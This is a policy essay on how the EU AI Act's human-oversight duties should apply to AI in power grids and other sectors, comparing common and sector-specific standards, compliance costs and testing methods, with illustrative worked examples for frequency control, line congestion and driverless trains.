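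The drafters could leave the numbers out, but Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. Prescribing a form of oversight doesn't solve this. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) advises power generators to adopt human-in-the-loop requirements for safety-critical decisions. That works for restoring supply after a blackout, but stopping a fall in frequency is also safety-critical, and it must happen too fast for a person to approve. Supporters of a common standard can reply that it could require each company to calculate how much time its people have to respond, without specifying a number or a form of oversight.

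Sector regulators also have safety rules that a general duty could disrupt. In a US nuclear plant, a protective action must run to completion once it starts. A general right to stop any automatic system would conflict with that rule if it applied to reactor protection. Kilian and colleagues found that companies in regulated sectors such as healthcare seemed better prepared for the AI Act, while education companies lacked that regulatory experience. Even so, one healthcare company that knew how medical device law applied to its imaging tools was unsure what would happen when it added language software.

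The argument from existing safety law is weaker where that law has gaps. NERC certifies grid operators without testing whether they can judge AI advice, and leaving AI oversight to NERC would not by itself close this gap. An energy regulator may know electrical equipment well but have little expertise in machine learning.

Sector advocates also object to the cost of duplicate duties. AI suppliers told Kilian and colleagues that they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. That is a lot for a company with fewer than 20 employees. If small suppliers leave the market, grid companies will have fewer tools to choose from.

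These interviews are useful evidence of what suppliers expected, but they don't show whether duplicate duties improve safety. The listed industries include transport, finance and manufacturing but not energy, and the costs are estimates from before the standards were finished. The researchers also have interests in the outcome. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works, while Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. Some of these interests can conflict, because a testing company can gain from additional rules that AI suppliers may not want.

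### Demands to amend the AI Act

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* for 24 more months before the duties for high-risk systems applied. It also wanted the standards to draw on existing industry practices wherever possible. Legislators eventually granted a shorter postponement.

The request for more time was reasonable. OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, which summarizes the Kilian interviews, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard, and the European standards bodies were planning about 35. No company would need to implement all of them in full, but a small supplier could still face several years of work. A delay gives companies time to prepare, but it does not settle who should write the rules.

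*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews and a workshop, describes human oversight as a recurring concern and recommends updating the provisions on it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's full study, which has the same title, also examines how complex the technical standards are and who gets to help write them.

Other demands were to move products out of the Act's direct reach. Legislators did this for machinery in 2026, and the European Commission proposed it for medical devices in December 2025. Supporters argue that manufacturers already have to pass a safety assessment under their own sector's law and shouldn't have to satisfy a second set of rules on the same risk. The danger is that the Act's requirements won't apply directly and the sector won't yet have its own equivalent. Article 14, for example, does not apply directly to aircraft, and aviation's replacement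 for it is still a proposal.

The EU has no agency that certifies control room software for the grid in the way that EASA certifies aircraft designs. If legislators removed electricity from the AI Act's high-risk list, they would have to create such an agency, give the task to an existing body, or accept that nobody would check the software.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, disputes an assumption both camps share, that requiring human oversight does some good. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Worse, the requirement can legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can cite the human overseer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

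The same could happen in a control room. Suppose a regulator refuses to let software respond to falls in frequency without human oversight. The company gives an operator a screen and a stop button, and the regulator approves the system. The software is no safer and the operator can't act within three seconds, but the operator can now be blamed if something goes wrong. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, describe a similar problem in defending smart grids against attack, where existing governance assumes that people are central to decisions that software could make faster.

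One reply is that Green studied government decisions, where an official may never learn that a decision was wrong. A grid operator can often see within minutes whether switching has relieved a line, and so has a better chance of learning when to trust the software. This distinction is fair for congestion, but it doesn't help with frequency control or with rare errors that leave no trace until something else fails.

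A better reply is to require proof that oversight works. The operator with the stop button would fail that test, so the company would have to rely on automatic protection and limits set in advance. Green similarly wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, support any proposed oversight with evidence, and submit both for public review before adopting the system. Abolishing oversight duties could be worse, because a company that doesn't have to provide an overseer has less reason to pay for training or keep a manual fallback.

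Even proof that a system can do the job doesn't settle whether a company should use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubts that either the AI Act or its technical standards will answer the difficult legal and political questions the Act raises. On the grid, one such question is how much extra blackout risk customers should accept for cheaper electricity. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worth taking.

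### Common outcomes with sector values

Bisconti and Galisai propose a middle position in which general standards set the methods and the evidence that companies must produce. These standards would include "hooks", places where each sector adds its own targets. For example, hospitals and railways could use the same tests of how a model performs on unfamiliar data but set different pass marks. For oversight, the hooks could cover response time, competence, permitted actions and fallback.

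Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that under this arrangement's two layers of rules, the AI authority and the sector regulator may each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard. They recommend training staff to understand both layers. They argue for the design but do not report a trial of it.

Parts of the energy industry are moving in this direction. EPRI's *SAFERai* page describes an initiative that extends existing frameworks with evidence, testing and guardrails for the electricity sector. The president of the US association of state utility regulators supports EPRI, and the association's members might adopt EPRI's results instead of writing their own guardrails. In Britain, the second edition of Ofgem's guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), gives sector-specific direction within existing energy rules.

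The most detailed proposal for the electricity sector is AAIGF-E, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector. Rana presents it in *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure* as an addition to NERC's cybersecurity standards. It has 111 controls in 11 areas of risk and links them to five existing frameworks, including NIST's. A company that already follows one of those frameworks could use the links to avoid repeating work.

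Rana also identifies a real gap, since he finds that no mandatory standard governs how AI output influences operators. But there is no evidence yet that his framework improves oversight. He published it in April 2026 on SSRN, which does not require peer review, and compared it on paper with NERC's rules in May. He offers pilot assessments but lists no results from a utility that has used the framework.

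The number of controls could also be a burden. If each one took two hours to check, checking a single AI tool would take 222 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. A company might reasonably spend that time on software that opens breakers but not on a program that sorts photographs of meters.

### One requirement in three settings

A common requirement could read:

> For each harm identified in the risk assessment, oversight must be able to prevent it in the time available. The company must state for each harm how much time there is, who or what will act in that time, what they may do, and what happens if they fail to act.

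The table fills this in for three tasks. The values are illustrative and build on the earlier examples.

| | Frequency control | Line congestion | Unattended train |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's task** | Setting the output of grid batteries | Recommending how to reroute power | Recognising obstacles on the track |
| **Harm to prevent** | Frequency falling to 49 Hz, where customers lose power | An overloaded line disconnecting and overloading others | Hitting a person |
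| **Time available** | 3.2 seconds | 15 minutes | Until the train is too close to stop |
| **Who or what acts in time** | Automatic control | An operator, who needs 11 minutes | Automatic braking |
| **Competence** | Engineers who can set and test the limits | An operator who has practised rejecting bad advice | Engineers who can test the sensors; control staff who can manage stopped trains |
| **Permitted actions** | AI controls at most 100 MW | AI recommends and the operator switches | At most 58 km/h |
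| **Fallback** | Conventional control from measured frequency | A tested switching sequence starts at minute 12 | The brakes apply if the sensors fail |

The 100 MW limit is based on the software's worst possible error, which is charging the batteries at full power when it should be discharging them at full power. With 100 MW of batteries, that is an error of 200 MW. If the grid has only 200 MW of other reserve to spare, the software can't safely control more than 100 MW of batteries.

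For congestion, the fallback changes the form of oversight after 12 minutes. Until then, the operator must approve any switching. After that, a sequence that engineers have already tested starts unless she cancels it. A two-minute sequence would finish one minute before the line would disconnect. This helps when two lines overload together, because she could not finish the second case in time by herself. The software must also confirm that the sequence is still safe under current conditions, since a storm may have disconnected other lines.

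The train's speed limit depends on how far away its sensors can detect an obstacle. If the system takes one second to recognise an obstacle and the train brakes at one metre per second squared, a train at 72 km/h needs 220 metres to stop. If the sensors have a range of only 150 metres, the train can't safely exceed about 58 km/h. At that speed it needs 146 metres to stop, so it would still hit somebody who fell on to the track 100 metres ahead. Where that could happen, the railway would have to add barriers or run trains more slowly.

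Under the common text, the company in all three settings has to identify the harm, calculate the time and name a fallback, and it can't present a person as the safeguard where that person would be too slow. All three systems would pass a rule that required only an override button, although the button would be useful mainly for congestion. Each sector still has to supply the numbers, the qualifications and the permitted actions, which depend on factors such as inertia, line ratings and braking.

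Under this wording, a grid company could identify the harm as damage to the conductor, which a relay prevents, and leave out customers' loss of supply. The common text should therefore require companies to count the loss of an essential service as a harm. The wording could also be too easy to satisfy when there is plenty of time. Enbridge's staff would have satisfied it on timing alone, so a pipeline standard would also need to require a fresh diagnosis.

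### How a company would show compliance

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test whether a company meets an oversight requirement. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

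| Task | What a checklist could confirm | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency control** | Engineers have approved the battery limits | Whether automatic control holds the frequency in simulated failures |
| **Line congestion** | The operator has training and authority to refuse advice | How often she accepts bad advice or rejects good advice on a busy shift, and how long she takes |
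| **Unattended train** | The company has recorded sensor range and braking distance | Whether the train stops for a dummy in rain and darkness |

Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, and they can expose basic failures such as an operator with no authority to refuse. But a company can satisfy every item on a checklist even if its operator is too slow. Tests come closer to measuring what is required, but they need specialists to design and interpret them, and results from one control room may not apply to another. For frequency control, tests mostly assess equipment, which avoids many of the difficulties of testing people.

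Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. That could miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A safer rule would be to require a test whenever the company relies on a person to catch an error that could cause serious harm. The common standard could specify how to run the test, and each sector could set the pass mark. This would also help suppliers. One manufacturer told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it developed its AI but didn't know which methods of validating the AI's performance would be acceptable.

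Britain's energy regulator is already considering part of this question. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* consults on good practice guidance for checking AI. How often companies have to repeat the checks will matter. If 40 operators each spend half a day in a simulator, one round takes 20 working days of staff time. Repeating it after every monthly update would take 240 days a year, more than one full-time job. A workable rule would need to define which updates change the operator's task enough to require a new test.
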